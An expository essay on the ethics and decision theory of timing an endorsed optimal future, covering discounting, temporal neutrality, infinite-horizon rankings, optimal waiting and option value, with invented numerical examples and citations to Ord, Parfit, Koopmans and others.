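# Whether to start an endorsed optimal future earlier or later, and whether the choice should stay the same over time

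## What exactly is being chosen?

The timing of a good future is a problem in ethics and decision theory. It arises when an agent (a person, a government or a generation) has settled which arrangement of the world it judges best, but not when that arrangement should begin. The agent has to decide whether an earlier start is better than a later one, and whether the answer should stay the same when it faces the choice again. Economists have studied parts of the problem as discounting, and philosophers have studied other parts in work on time preference, population ethics and repeated choices.

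In the simplest version, an agent can start the endorsed order, the future world order that it judges best among those available, either now or in 20 years. Until it starts, the status quo continues. The endorsed order need not be exotic. The Cold Takes blog essay *Visualizing Utopia* begins with a world exactly like today's except that cancer does not exist, which is about the most conservative utopia its author could think of. Most people offered that world now or in 20 years would say now, but probably because people would die of cancer in the meantime, not because they care about the date itself.

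A forum post, *The greatest good for the greatest number*, asks how to choose between a good that starts soonest, one that ends last and one that lasts longest. A commenter gave an example of each: a year of fun starting today, a year of fun starting in three years, and two years of fun starting in one year. Someone who cares much less about later goods would choose the year that starts today, while someone who wants the most fun would choose the two years. The commenter also gave a reason to choose the latest start: if a villain is going to kill everyone as soon as the fun stops, that option leaves the most time to stop him.

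"Optimal" here means the best of the available options in the agent's present judgement. The best flat on the market this week is optimal in that sense, even though next week's listings may include a better one. History supports this modest reading. *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for* points out that writers since Plato have described utopias that look dystopian to later readers, and that each generation was confident in its own. An agent that takes this record seriously should expect a better option to appear later, though its later judgement can also be worse.

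The start time, the calendar date on which the endorsed order begins, is easy to confuse with the choice time, the date on which the agent has to choose. If a patient calls a dentist on Monday and books an appointment for Friday, the choice time is Monday and the start time is Friday. If the receptionist rings on Thursday and offers the following week instead, Thursday is a new choice time, and the patient can still keep the Friday appointment. In *Discounting for climate change*, the philosopher Greaves builds this distinction into her notation by making the weight on a benefit depend on both the date of the benefit and the date on which someone evaluates it.

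### Four things to settle first

The agent can't tell whether starting earlier or later is better until it knows what the status quo is worth, whether a delay shortens the good period or only postpones it, whether the order improves during the wait, and who is alive at the start.

An invented example, used throughout, shows why. The status quo is worth 2 units of value a year and the endorsed order 10. If the endorsed order starts now, it runs for 100 years, and nothing of value follows. The philosopher Ord adds up value year by year in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, where he draws the value of humanity at each moment as a curve and takes the area under it as the value of the future.

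| Case | Start now | Start in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| The end stays at year 100 | 1,000 | 840 |
| The end moves to year 120 | 1,000 | 1,040 |
| The end moves, and the status quo is worth −2 a year | 1,000 | 960 |
| The end stays, and the later order is worth 13 a year | 1,000 | 1,080 |

If the end date is fixed, a twenty-year wait shortens the endorsed order by twenty years. Those years yield 2 units each instead of 10, so the delay loses 160 units. If the end date also moves twenty years later, the endorsed order still lasts a full century, and the twenty status quo years before it add 40 units.

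Ord derives both results in general form for a future brought forward by a small interval. If the end date stays fixed, the gain is the final value per year minus the current value per year, multiplied by the interval. If the end also comes earlier, the loss is the current value per year multiplied by the interval. A delay has the opposite effect in each case.

Which formula applies depends on what ends the good period. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) lists the sun burning out and an asteroid strike among the ends whose date doesn't depend on progress. It lists running out of resources, decadence and nuclear war among those that come sooner if progress does. In the second case, the essay compares an early start to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving. The listener reaches the great songs sooner but hears one fewer good song.

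The gain of 40 also depends on the status quo being worth having. If the world has more bad than good in it, at −2 units a year, the same wait loses 40, and at zero it makes no difference. So two people who agree about everything in the endorsed order can still disagree about when to start it if they disagree about how good life is now.

Even with a fixed end, waiting can be better if the order improves in the meantime. An order worth 12 units a year from year 20 would only match an immediate start, but one worth 13 would be better. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026), a working paper on when to launch AI systems that far exceed human abilities, compares that decision to the one facing a patient with severe heart disease, who must decide whether and when to have risky surgery. A more skilful surgeon may become available later, but the patient may die first.

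That risk raises the question of who is alive at the start, which the totals in the table do not show. Bostrom puts deaths worldwide at 170,000 a day. At that rate about 1.2 billion people die in 20 years, most of them alive today. Suppose one of them is a woman with 15 years left, and the 2 and the 10 are what a year is worth to her. She gets 150 units if the endorsed order starts now and 30 if it starts in 20 years. She never sees the later order, so it makes no difference to her whether it is worth 13 units a year or 1,000. In the case where the end of the good period moves, waiting gives the world a higher total, but she loses 120 units.

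All these sums work only if value can be dated and added up, as Ord acknowledges. His framework suits theories that add up wellbeing over time and some person-affecting views, but not a theory that ranks futures by the average wellbeing of everyone who will ever live, because nobody can calculate that average one year at a time. It also leaves out parts of morality that are not about value, such as personal freedoms. If an agent thinks it is wrong to impose even the best order on people who have not agreed to it, the agent has a reason for delay that the table does not include.

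### How much a date can count

If the status quo returns after the endorsed century, instead of nothing as in the earlier example, both start times give 1,040 units over 120 years and differ only in when the good century falls. According to temporal neutrality, this difference does not matter, because the date of a good does not in itself affect how much it counts. *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality* (Brink, 2010) uses the everyday example of preventive dental care, where a temporally neutral person accepts some unpleasantness now for a greater good later. It quotes the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick: "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now."

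Neutrality rules out preferring a good merely because of when it occurs. A neutral person may still prefer a present good because it is more certain, or save money for a decade in which she will enjoy it more. Brink treats both choices as applications of neutrality, because the goods differ in certainty or size as well as in date.

Pure time preference, the opposite attitude, gives a good less weight merely because it comes later. Ord's example is a person who simply prefers one treat now to two later. He doubts that such people are common, because experiments can't easily distinguish a considered preference of this kind from weakness of will.

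A discount rate is the yearly rate at which the weight on later goods falls. A lender who values £103 next year the same as £100 today discounts money at 3 per cent. If value itself is discounted at 3 per cent, compounded continuously, its weight falls to about 0.55 after 20 years and 0.05 after 100. The first year of the delayed endorsed order would then count for about 5.5 units instead of 10.

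Most published discount rates apply to money or consumption, and pure time preference is only one part of them. Greaves reports that, in two well-known economic studies of climate change, Nicholas Stern used a rate of 1.4 per cent, with 0.1 percentage points for pure time preference, and William Nordhaus used 5 per cent, with 1 percentage point for it. The rest comes from the expectation that later people will be richer and so will get less out of an extra pound. The 2 and the 10 are already amounts of value, so only pure time preference could apply to them.

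Not everyone accepts neutrality, even between goods of equal size and certainty. In *The Sooner the Better*, Saad imagines a bowl of blueberries that would give him the same pleasure and nourishment whether he ate it this morning or later in the day, and argues that he should eat it now. On one theory of time, the "growing block", past events go on existing, so if time is finite, an earlier pleasure will have existed for longer in the end. If there is even a small chance that this adds to its value, eating the blueberries earlier is the better choice. Saad says the argument does not come close to justifying a discount rate, so it might break the tie at 1,040 but does not justify overruling a gap of 40 units.

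The phrase "better bet" relies on expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A picnic worth 10 in sunshine and 2 in rain, with a 30 per cent chance of rain, has an expected value of 7.6. Greaves ranks courses of action by expected value, and an agent that is unsure how its endorsed order will turn out can do the same.

Another question is whose welfare to count. On the impersonal view, all welfare counts equally, whoever has it and whether or not that person exists yet. On a person-affecting view, outcomes matter through their effects on particular people. If a couple is deciding whether to have a child who would very probably be happy, the impersonal view treats the child's happiness as a reason to go ahead, but a typical person-affecting view does not, because nobody is worse off if the child never exists.

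Person-affecting views differ over which people they include. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* states the intuition broadly, saying that an act can be wrong only if it makes things worse for some existing or future person. Bostrom uses a narrower standard and considers only the interests of people who exist now. On his standard, the interests of the woman with 15 years left count for far more in choosing the date than they do on the impersonal view, which also counts everyone born later.

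### The same choice, asked again

Suppose the agent decides in year 0 to wait until year 20, but has to choose again in year 10. It can now start at once or keep waiting. If it has learned nothing new, should it still prefer year 20? A plan that still ranks first under those conditions is usually called "time-consistent".

Everyday judgements can fail this test. Greaves describes Ben, who on Monday can choose between one doughnut on Tuesday and two on Wednesday. Ben cuts the weight of future pleasure by 60 per cent for each day he must wait, but gives past pleasures the same weight as present ones. On Monday the two Wednesday doughnuts count for 0.8 times as much as the Tuesday one, so he chooses the single doughnut. By Wednesday he thinks two would have been better, and he could have predicted on Monday that he would.

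The agent may delay more than once, because in year 20 it may again have the option of starting immediately or waiting another 20 years. In the earlier case where the end moves, waiting gained 40 units. If the endorsed order will still last its full century whenever it begins, waiting gains another 40 units in year 20 and another 40 in year 40. An agent that always chose the higher total would never start the endorsed order, even though each time it chose, it judged that order the best available.

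## If only the date changes, is an earlier start better?

Each time an agent postpones the start by 20 years, it gains 40 units from the extra years of the status quo, assuming the good period will last just as long. The wait doesn't make the good period any better. If the assumption is wrong and the wait shortens the good period by 20 years, the agent loses 160 units overall. Both figures stay the same if the invented example covers a thousand years instead of a century, still with 2 units a year before the start and 10 after it.

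| Case | Start in year 0 | Start in year 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything ends in year 1,000 | 10,000 | 9,840 |
| The endorsed order lasts 1,000 years whenever it starts | 10,000 | 10,040 |
| The order lasts 1,000 years, and the status quo is worth −2 a year | 10,000 | 9,960 |
| Value discounted at 3 per cent a year, with either ending | 333 | 213 |

Making the future ten times as long doesn't change the comparison between start dates, because a delay only alters what happens at the beginning and at the end. Ord shows this for a future of almost any shape by dividing it into pieces. If the agent moves the start from year 20 to year 0, this removes 20 status quo years from the beginning and, with a fixed end date, adds 20 years of the endorsed order at the end. The 980 years in between appear in every version, so their number and quality don't affect the comparison.

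The formula is exact here only because value stays constant before and after the start. In a more realistic history, it is an approximation that suits small shifts. Ord estimates that if value changes by less than 5 per cent a year, the formula is accurate to within 5 per cent for shifts of up to a year. He adds that advancing everything by a year might take roughly the combined effort of everyone alive for a year, so 20 years is a very large shift by his standards. Bostrom used a similar model in 2003 to estimate how much value would be lost through delay.

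The agent can work with probabilities even though nobody knows much about what will end the good period. In a note to the Forethought essay, Ord points out that if the final years are ten times as good as present ones, advancing progress is good in expectation even if there is only a 10 per cent chance that the end date is fixed. In the invented example the final years are five times as good, so the threshold is 20 per cent. That threshold may be hard to reach, because the same essay cites the fossil record as evidence that natural extinction risk is below 1 in 1,000 per century, and the larger risks seem to come from progress itself.

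The end may also move by less than the start. If a 20-year delay pushes the end back by 16 years, both starts come to 10,000, so waiting is better only if the end moves by more than 16 years. Ord also mentions that bringing the future forward might skip the dangers of the next few years along with their value. An advance can then be worth having even though every later danger also arrives sooner.

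If the status quo is bad and waiting doesn't improve the order, an earlier start is better. With the status quo at −2 units a year, the delay loses 40 units if the end date moves later along with the start, and 240 if the end date stays fixed.

Discounting also favours the early start, whatever ends the good period. At 3 per cent a year, value in year 1,000 has a weight of about one ten-trillionth, so the agent can ignore any change in the end date. A much lower rate would be enough. If the order lasts 1,000 years whenever it starts, a delay gives up 8 units a year for the first 20 years, 160 in total, and gains 10 units a year for 20 years about a millennium later, 200 in total. The two balance if value a thousand years away counts for four-fifths as much as value now, which corresponds to a discount rate of about 0.022 per cent a year. Even the 0.1 per cent that Stern used for pure time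 preference is more than four times as high.

Ord finds this kind of argument for an early start troubling. In his essay for Forethought, he writes that if an advance is bad from a patient point of view and good only after discounting, the case for it amounts to taking from the future to benefit the present. In the example, the people who would have lived in the last 20 years of the order lose out. Discounting gives their loss almost no weight but does not make up for it.

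### Does lateness itself count against a good?

A rate that can settle the choice by itself needs a good defence, and Sidgwick (1907), in *The Methods of Ethics*, thought it could not have one. He held it as self-evident as a mathematical axiom that one ought not to prefer a smaller present good to a greater future good, after allowing for any difference in certainty. He reasoned that a person's overall good is a quantity made up of parts, and that coming earlier does not make a part any bigger.

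That principle covers a single life. An endorsed order that runs for a thousand years outlasts everybody in it, so the agent also needs a principle about different people. Sidgwick thought it just as evident that the good of any one individual matters no more, from the point of view of the universe, than the good of any other. Someone who accepts both principles cannot consistently discount the good of later people.

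For a long time the leading economists agreed with him. Callender, in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, cites Stanley Jevons, who wrote in 1871 that how much a future pleasure moves someone now depends on its size, its probability and its distance in time. Jevons thought that a being of perfect good sense would ignore the distance. Arthur Pigou blamed impatience on a faulty "telescopic faculty" that makes later pleasures look smaller than they are. Frank Ramsey, who worked out in 1928 how much a nation should save, attributed impatience to weakness of imagination and refused to discount later enjoyments.

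Explaining where impatience comes from doesn't show that it is a mistake. Derek Parfit's work is the best place to look for an argument that it is. In *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate* (1981), he argued against the rate that economists apply to large public projects, where the costs come at once and the benefits take many years. A few years later, in *Rationality and Time*, he looked more closely at impatience within one life. He invented a man called Proximus, who knows all the facts and thinks clearly, but still cares more about his nearer future just because it is nearer. Given a choice between a mild pain soon and a much worse one later, Proximus often picks the worse one. Parfit says the best objection to him is that the timing of a pain makes no difference to what it is like.

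Parfit then shows that a purely self-interested critic can't use this objection. Such a critic cares who feels a pain, even though somebody else's pain hurts just as much. So Proximus can ask why it shouldn't also matter when a pain is felt. This is awkward for a theory of prudence, but not for an agent that is choosing a date for the whole world and already counts everyone's welfare equally. That agent can use the objection against favouring particular people as well as particular times.

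In another of Parfit's cases, which is harder to dismiss, a patient wakes up in hospital, unable to remember whether he had ten hours of agonising surgery yesterday or will have one hour of it today. Most people in his position would hope for the ten hours, because those would be over. If that preference is not irrational, timing can sometimes matter to a reasonable person. But the case does little to support an earlier start. The patient cares whether the pain is over, and at the moment of choosing, all of the endorsed order is still in the future under either start date.

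It is also doubtful whether people are impatient on behalf of others. Ord cites experiments by Shane Frederick in which people were roughly indifferent to the timing of benefits and costs to others, such as their children or future generations. People's impatience for their own benefits may therefore be very weak evidence about when a future world order should begin.

Discounting future welfare disadvantages some people who are already alive, as well as the unborn. *"Future generations" are already here* (2012), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, points out that generations overlap, so discounting gives a younger person's lifetime welfare less weight than an older person's. At an annual rate of 3 per cent, the life of a daughter born when her mother was 25 counts for a little under half as much as her mother's, if the two lives go equally well. Many people who are comfortable with discounting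 the welfare of people in the twenty-third century would probably object to that.

A defender of discounting could argue that people are allowed to favour those close to them, as Mogensen does in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, where delta is the rate of pure time preference. He accepts that moral philosophers broadly agree on a rate of zero, but suggests that they may have overlooked agent-relative reasons, which depend on who is acting. The usual example is a parent's reason to put her own child first. Parfit had already objected that such reasons don't justify discounting grave harms. For example, a father may spend his money on his daughter's education instead of a stranger's, but he may not poison the stranger's well to pay for it.

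Whether that objection applies to the start date depends on whether delay harms anyone or only withholds a benefit. Either way, Mogensen's reasons concern the agent's relation to the people affected, so they would favour year 500 if everyone the agent cared about were going to live then.

The economist Tjalling Koopmans offered a different argument in 1960. He showed that impatience follows from conditions that an orderly ranking of endless futures might be expected to meet, though impatience is not itself one of them. He treated a future as a stream of yearly outcomes and assumed that there is a best stream and a worst one. A change in the first year must be able to make a difference. The ranking of options for the first year must not depend on what follows, and the ranking of what follows must not depend on the first year. Putting the same first year in front of two streams must not change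 which is better (a form of stationarity). The ranking must also be continuous, so that tiny changes in every year can't cause a sudden jump. With a somewhat stronger independence condition, the only rankings that meet all the conditions add up yearly value at a constant positive discount rate.

Neutrality conflicts with continuity. If all years count equally, gaining a thousandth of a unit every year for ever is better than gaining one extra unit this year, because the small gains add up to more than one unit after a little over a thousand years. The same is true of a millionth of a unit a year, or any smaller gain above zero. But if the yearly gain is exactly zero, the single unit is better, and this sudden change in ranking is inconsistent with continuity. A 3 per cent annual discount removes the jump, because a thousandth of a unit a year for ever is then worth only about a thirtieth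 of a unit.

Koopmans's theorem shows what an agent must give up to stay neutral about endless futures, but not that the agent would be wrong to give it up. Someone who thinks that an everlasting gain, however small, beats a single year's gain will regard the jump as correct. The theorem also doesn't apply to a future that ends in year 1,000, where undiscounted sums are finite. Ord avoids the difficulty by considering only futures of finite length, however long. He adds that discounting at a constant rate doesn't reliably keep the sum finite, since value might grow as fast as the discount shrinks it.

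Social scientists usually treat discounting at a constant rate as the standard of rationality, but Callender doubts that they should. On this standard, if a sweet tomorrow is worth half as much as one today, a sweet the day after must be worth a quarter. Paul Samuelson introduced the model in 1937 largely because it was easy to work with, and he denied that it had any bearing on welfare. It became a standard of rationality after Robert Strotz argued in 1955 that only a constant rate lets people stick to their plans.

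Callender objects that this standard is very weak. It constrains the pattern of the discount but not its size, so a person who cares about almost nothing beyond this afternoon can meet it perfectly. A rate of zero meets it too. The standard therefore can't help an agent choose between the 9,840 and the 213 in the table, which come from the same future at different rates. The best case Callender can build for the standard also relies on the idea that position in time alone has no moral relevance. He ultimately rejects that case, and he is writing about individuals, not societies. But anyone who fully accepts the idea seems to have a reason to stop discounting altogether, not just to discount evenly.

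Saad prefers earlier goods because, on the growing block theory, they will have existed for longer when time ends. This reason has nothing to do with impatience. To derive the preference, he has to assume that past events continue to have value in the way that present ones do. He also needs what he calls Amplification, the principle that of two otherwise similar good events, the one that will have existed for longer is better.

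Saad thinks a small credence in all this is enough, because on most other theories of time, such as the view that only the present exists, an event's date doesn't affect how long it exists.

The shrinking block theory gives a reason to start later. It holds that the future already exists and events drop out of reality as they pass, so later goods exist for longer. If this theory and the growing block were equally likely, their effects might cancel, but Saad argues that they aren't. The growing block fits the common belief that the future is open and the past is not, and it explains what makes statements about the past true. The shrinking block does neither, and it has almost no defenders.

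A better objection is to Amplification. When most people say that a longer pleasure is better, they mean one that takes longer to enjoy. An hour's pleasure that goes on existing in the past for a million years is still an hour's pleasure. Saad raises this objection himself and admits that it weakens the support for his principle. He falls back on the claim that Amplification is at least more plausible than its opposite, on which goods get worse the longer they have existed.

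The effect would be tiny even if Amplification were certainly true. If time lasted ten billion years and a pleasure's value grew in proportion to how long it existed, having the pleasure 20 years sooner would increase its value by two parts in a billion.

### What if the endorsed order never ends?

If the endorsed order never ends, a delay can't move its end date. Suppose it produces 10 units a year forever once it starts. The total is infinite whether it starts in year 0 or year 20, so comparing totals no longer shows which start is better.

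The running totals can still be compared. From year 20 onwards, the early start is always 160 units ahead. After 100 years, for example, it has produced 1,000 units and the late start 840. In the 1960s, economists including Carl Christian von Weizsäcker and David Gale developed the overtaking criterion for the same problem. It counts one future as better than another if its running total is always higher after some date. The early start is better by this test, without any discounting.

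Ramsey had avoided the problem in another way. He assumed a highest attainable level of enjoyment, which he called "bliss", and added up how far each year fell short of it instead of how much enjoyment each year contained. If bliss is 10 units a year, the early start never falls short. The late start falls short by 8 units a year for 20 years, or 160 in all, and by nothing afterwards. Both totals are now finite, and the difference between the dates is the same as before.

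A simpler rule would have been enough to rank the early start higher in this pair of futures. Saad cites Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan's principle that if two worlds contain the same locations, the one that is better at some of them and worse at none is the better world. If the locations are years, the early start is better for the first 20 years and equal from then on.

The overtaking criterion can also handle cases where the year-by-year rule gives no answer. Suppose setting up the order takes its whole first year, and that year is worth nothing. The early start is then worse in one year, with 0 units against the status quo's 2, so the year-by-year rule can't rank the pair. But the early start's total moves ahead in its second year, and its lead settles at 160 again once the late start has gone through its own set-up year.

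This result doesn't fit easily with the finite case. If the order lasts a fixed number of years whenever it begins, waiting gains 40 units, whether the order lasts a thousand years or a trillion. If the order lasts for ever, waiting loses 160. The 200-unit difference is the value of the 20 years that a delay adds at the end of a finite future. Those years count however distant they are, but an endless future has no end at which to add them.

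Ord is suspicious of endless models for much the same reason. In the essay for Forethought, he compares them to a Ponzi scheme, in which benefits are always borrowed from the next year and never have to be repaid. An agent that expects a very long but finite future shouldn't use an endless model to approximate it, because the approximation can give the opposite answer about when to start.

### Comparing years or comparing people

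The endless case has a further complication, which is clearest if the world is empty and worth nothing until the endorsed order begins. After that, one person lives in each year, and each life is worth 10 units. The list of people is endless, and it is the same whichever start date the agent chooses. If the order starts in year 0, Ada lives in year 0 and Bruno in year 1. If it starts in year 20, Ada lives in year 20 and Bruno in year 21.

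| What the agent compares | Start in year 0 | Start in year 20 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years 0 to 19 | 10 each | 0 each | Early start better |
| Every year from 20 on | 10 | 10 | Equal |
| Ada, Bruno and everyone after them | 10 each | 10 each | Equal |

The early start is 200 units ahead from year 20 onwards when the two futures are compared year by year, so the overtaking criterion ranks it higher. But if we compare them person by person, the two dates are equally good, because Ada and everyone after her have the same lives either way. No one exists during the empty years, so a later start doesn't make anyone wait.

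If the list stopped after a thousand people, the disagreement would vanish, because both dates would produce 10,000 units in total and everyone would do equally well under either. So a criterion that applies no discount, and under which swapping the contents of any two years makes no difference, still ranks an endless future higher if it starts sooner. Temporal neutrality seems to rule this out, since only the date has changed.

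The two sides can also prefer opposite options. Suppose the agent could space the lives out, with one person every two years instead of one every year, and each life worth 11 units instead of 10. Everyone on the list would be better off, but the world would average 5.5 units a year instead of 10, so the overtaking criterion would reject the change.

Anyone who thinks that welfare matters because it matters to somebody will find comparing people more convincing here. No life contains any of the 200-unit lead, so it's hard to say what the lead consists of. Comparing years is more practical, though, because the same years exist whichever date the agent picks. In the real world, a 20-year delay would change who is born, so there would be no single list of people to compare across the two dates. The two methods can give the same answer in the original endless example, where people do live through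 the status quo. If the same people live in the same years under either date, a delay makes those alive in the first 20 years worse off and nobody better off.

### Can every endless future have a score?

A formula that gave every endless future a number would let the agent find the best start date. Two conditions seem reasonable for such a formula. If one future is better than another in some year and worse in none, it should score higher (the Pareto condition). If two years swap their contents, the score should stay the same (anonymity), because otherwise the formula would favour one date over another.

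Peter Diamond showed in 1965 that no complete and continuous ranking of endless streams can satisfy both Pareto and anonymity. He did not need Koopmans's requirements about independence or about adding a common first year, so giving those up would not rescue neutrality. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that dropping continuity doesn't help either if the aim is a numerical score, because no function that assigns a real number to every endless stream can satisfy both conditions.

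In a simplified proof, we list all the fractions between 0 and 1 in some order and assign one to each year. We then pick any number in that range, say 0.4, and build a future that is good in every year whose fraction is below 0.4 and bad in all the others. If we make one more year good, the improved future scores higher by the Pareto condition, which leaves a gap between the two scores.

The same steps give a gap for 0.5. Infinitely many years have fractions between 0.4 and 0.5, and these years are good in the 0.5 future but bad in the original 0.4 future. So the unimproved 0.5 future must be better than the improved 0.4 future, if necessary after swapping two years, which anonymity allows. The gap for 0.5 therefore lies entirely above the gap for 0.4. Every number between 0 and 1 needs a separate gap, and every gap contains at least one fraction. But there are more numbers between 0 and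 1 than fractions, so there can't be enough gaps.

This rules out a universal score, but some futures can still be compared. The overtaking criterion satisfies both conditions, and the proof doesn't apply to it because it gives no scores and leaves some pairs unranked, such as two futures whose running totals keep overtaking each other for ever. Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that a complete ranking meeting both conditions exists if it doesn't have to be continuous or represented by numbers. His proof doesn't construct one, and later results by William Zame and Luc Lauwers indicate that nobody could write one down explicitly.

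The agent in the endless example doesn't need a complete ranking to choose between year 0 and year 20. If each entry in a stream stands for a year, the Pareto condition is enough to rank year 0 higher. But the theorems don't determine what the entries should stand for. In the world that is empty before the start, the agent could let each entry stand for a person instead. Both dates would then produce the same stream: 10 units for Ada, 10 for Bruno and 10 for everyone after them.

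## How long is it worth waiting for a better version?

An agent that waits usually expects a better version of the future than it could start now, because doctors will know more, technology will be cheaper, or people will have had time to design better institutions. If its values stay fixed, it can judge every version by the same standard. Waiting to find out which values are right is a separate problem, because that standard may change.

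Each extra year of waiting replaces a year of the endorsed order with a year of the status quo, so the agent loses the difference in value between them. Waiting also makes the order slightly better in every year that it runs. The agent should keep waiting as long as that improvement, added up over all the remaining years, is larger than the loss, and start when the two are equal.

In a new invented example, everything ends in year 1,000 and the status quo is worth 2 units a year. An order that begins in year s is worth 10 − 4e^(−s/50) units a year from then on, where e is about 2.718. An order that begins at once is therefore worth 6 units a year, and every 35 years or so of waiting halves the shortfall from 10.

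| Start | Yearly worth of the order | Total by year 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 6.00 | 6,000 |
| Year 20 | 7.32 | 7,212 |
| Year 50 | 8.53 | 8,202 |
| Year 112 | 9.57 | 8,726 |
| Year 200 | 9.93 | 8,341 |
| Year 500 | 10.00 | 6,000 |

Waiting s years gives a total of 2s + (1,000 − s)(10 − 4e^(−s/50)), which peaks at about 112 years. In year 0, waiting one more year improves the order by about 0.08 units a year, or 80 units over the millennium, and loses only 4. By year 50, the gain from another year has fallen to 28 units and the loss has risen to 6.5. The gain and loss are equal, at about 7.6 units, in year 112. By year 200, another year gains just over 1 unit and loses nearly 8.

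The agent doesn't have to hit the date exactly, since starting in year 100 or year 125 loses only 13 units. Large errors lose much more, though. Waiting until year 500 makes the order almost perfect, but the total is no higher than for an immediate start, because half the time has gone.

When waiting improves the future, the future's length matters a great deal, because an improvement is worth more if it lasts longer. The best start would be about year 15 if everything ended in year 100, and about year 229 if everything ended in year 10,000. When only the date changed, making the future ten times as long made no difference to the comparison.

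These results assume that the order keeps the quality it had when it began. If it instead keeps improving, so that in any year it is as good as a version begun that year, starting at once yields about 9,800 units, more than any date in the table. The case for waiting is therefore strongest when the start fixes something permanently, such as a constitution that nobody can amend. If people can repair the order while living in it, the agent can start early, gain the extra good years, and still get most of the improvements.

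### When to cut a tree

Foresters have a similar problem. A tree gains value as it grows, but its owner could instead sell the timber and earn interest on the money. Helmedag (2018), in *From 1849 Back to 1788*, quotes the textbook answer for a single crop, which is to cut the tree when its growth rate equals the interest rate. If a tree worth £1,000 will be worth £1,050 next year and the interest rate is 3 per cent, the owner should wait, because selling now would leave her with only £1,030. Once the tree is worth £2,000 and gains only £60 a year, or 3 per cent, she gains nothing more by waiting.

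An agent that discounts future value can use almost the same rule. A growing tree yields nothing until its owner cuts it, but the status quo yields 2 units a year while the agent waits. So the agent should start when the growth rate of the order's advantage over the status quo falls to the discount rate. In year 0 the advantage is 4 units a year and is growing by 0.08, or 2 per cent, so an agent with a discount rate of 3 per cent should start immediately.

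A lower discount rate justifies a longer wait. At 1 per cent a year, the best start is about year 20. At the 0.1 per cent that Stern used for pure time preference, it is about year 93, not far from year 112, the best start with no discounting. Two agents could therefore agree about the order and how quickly it will improve, yet choose dates more than seventy years apart.

Without discounting, the end of the world has a similar effect to a discount rate. In year 112 there are 888 years left, so waiting another year uses up about 0.11 per cent of the remaining time. The order's advantage is also growing by about 0.11 per cent a year at that point.

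When people choose among single dated outcomes, many different discount rates fit the same choices, as Benoît and Ok (2005) point out in *Delay Aversion*. We therefore can't infer how impatient someone is from the date she chooses. For example, if we halve a tree owner's discount rate and replace each value with its square root, both sides of the cutting rule halve and the date stays the same. The rate is meaningful only once we have settled how to measure value, which the 2 and the 10 do by assumption.

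### Irreversible starts

So far the agent has known exactly how good each version will be. Suppose instead that the order is equally likely to work as intended, yielding 10 units a year, or to fail, yielding 0. Nobody can reverse it once it starts, and waiting doesn't improve it. Its expected value is 5 units a year, compared with 2 for the status quo. Over 1,000 years, starting now yields an expected 5,000 units and keeping the status quo yields 2,000, so starting immediately looks clearly worthwhile.

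Now suppose researchers will know by year 20 whether the order works. The agent can wait for their answer and start only if the order works. Half the time it gets 20 years of the status quo and 980 good years, a total of 9,840. Otherwise it keeps the status quo throughout and gets 2,000. The average is 5,920, so waiting is better by 920 units.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, identified this reason for delay in environmental decisions. In their basic model, a planner can develop a piece of land now or leave it alone and decide later. Development is permanent, and the planner will know more about its benefits later. Analysts often replaced the uncertain benefits with their average, then compared the totals. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits that he had done this himself,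 although it may seem irrational.

The averages leave out the value of being able to respond to what one learns. From year 20 on, an informed agent gets 9,800 units if the order works and 1,960 from the status quo if it doesn't, an average of 5,880. An agent deciding on the averages alone would start the order and expect 4,900. The difference of 980 is the option value, the benefit of keeping the choice open until more is known. Option value is never negative, because an informed agent can ignore the information and do what it would have done without it. It doesn't depend on risk aversion, since both agents maximise expected value.

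Dixit and Pindyck, in *Investment under Uncertainty*, made a similar argument about firms. In Fisher's summary, a firm can build a factory that will make one widget a year for ever. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the factory costs £1,000 and the interest rate is 10 per cent. A widget sells for £100 this year and, from next year on, for either £150 or £50, with equal probability. Building now brings in an expected £1,100, for a profit of £100. If the firm waits a year, it builds only if the price goes up, for a profit of £650. Allowing for the even odds and a year's interest, waiting is worth about £295 today, so a firm that builds now because it expects a profit gives up almost £200.

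Fisher argues that the two theories define the same quantity. They give the same number if the decision-maker would have waited even without the prospect of learning anything. But in the example of the uncertain order, the agent would otherwise have started at once. The information is worth 980 units, but the agent loses an expected 3 units in each of the 20 years of delay, so waiting leaves it only 920 units ahead. The agent should use the smaller figure to decide whether to wait.

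An agent choosing a start date mainly needs to know whether it will learn anything by waiting. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn as the conditions for this kind of option value. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed that information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. That assumption is plausible for the price of widgets but much less so for a new kind of society, which people may have to live in before they can tell how good it is. If the agent learns nothing by waiting, a 20-year delay lowers its expected total from 5,000 to 4,940.

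Whether the start can be reversed matters just as much. If the agent could return to the status quo in year 20, and would learn the truth by then either way, starting immediately would be worth 5,980 and waiting would be worth 5,920. A small trial might also give the agent some of the information without committing the whole world.

If waiting is the only way to learn and the start is permanent, a long wait can be worthwhile. In the example, each year of delay lowers the value of waiting for the answer by 4 units, so waiting is still worthwhile if the answer takes up to 250 years to arrive. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1986) modelled business investments whose costs and benefits both fluctuate, and found that under reasonable assumptions a firm should wait until the benefits are twice the costs. That ratio depends on how markets behave, so it can't be applied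 to a world order, but the result shows that waiting can be better even when a project is already well worth doing.

### When every date is too early

In all these examples, waiting eventually stops being worthwhile. In 1983 the philosopher John Pollock imagined a case where it never does, which Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints. A bottle of EverBetter Wine keeps improving for ever. However long its owner has waited, the wine would be better the next day, but if she always waits, she never drinks it.

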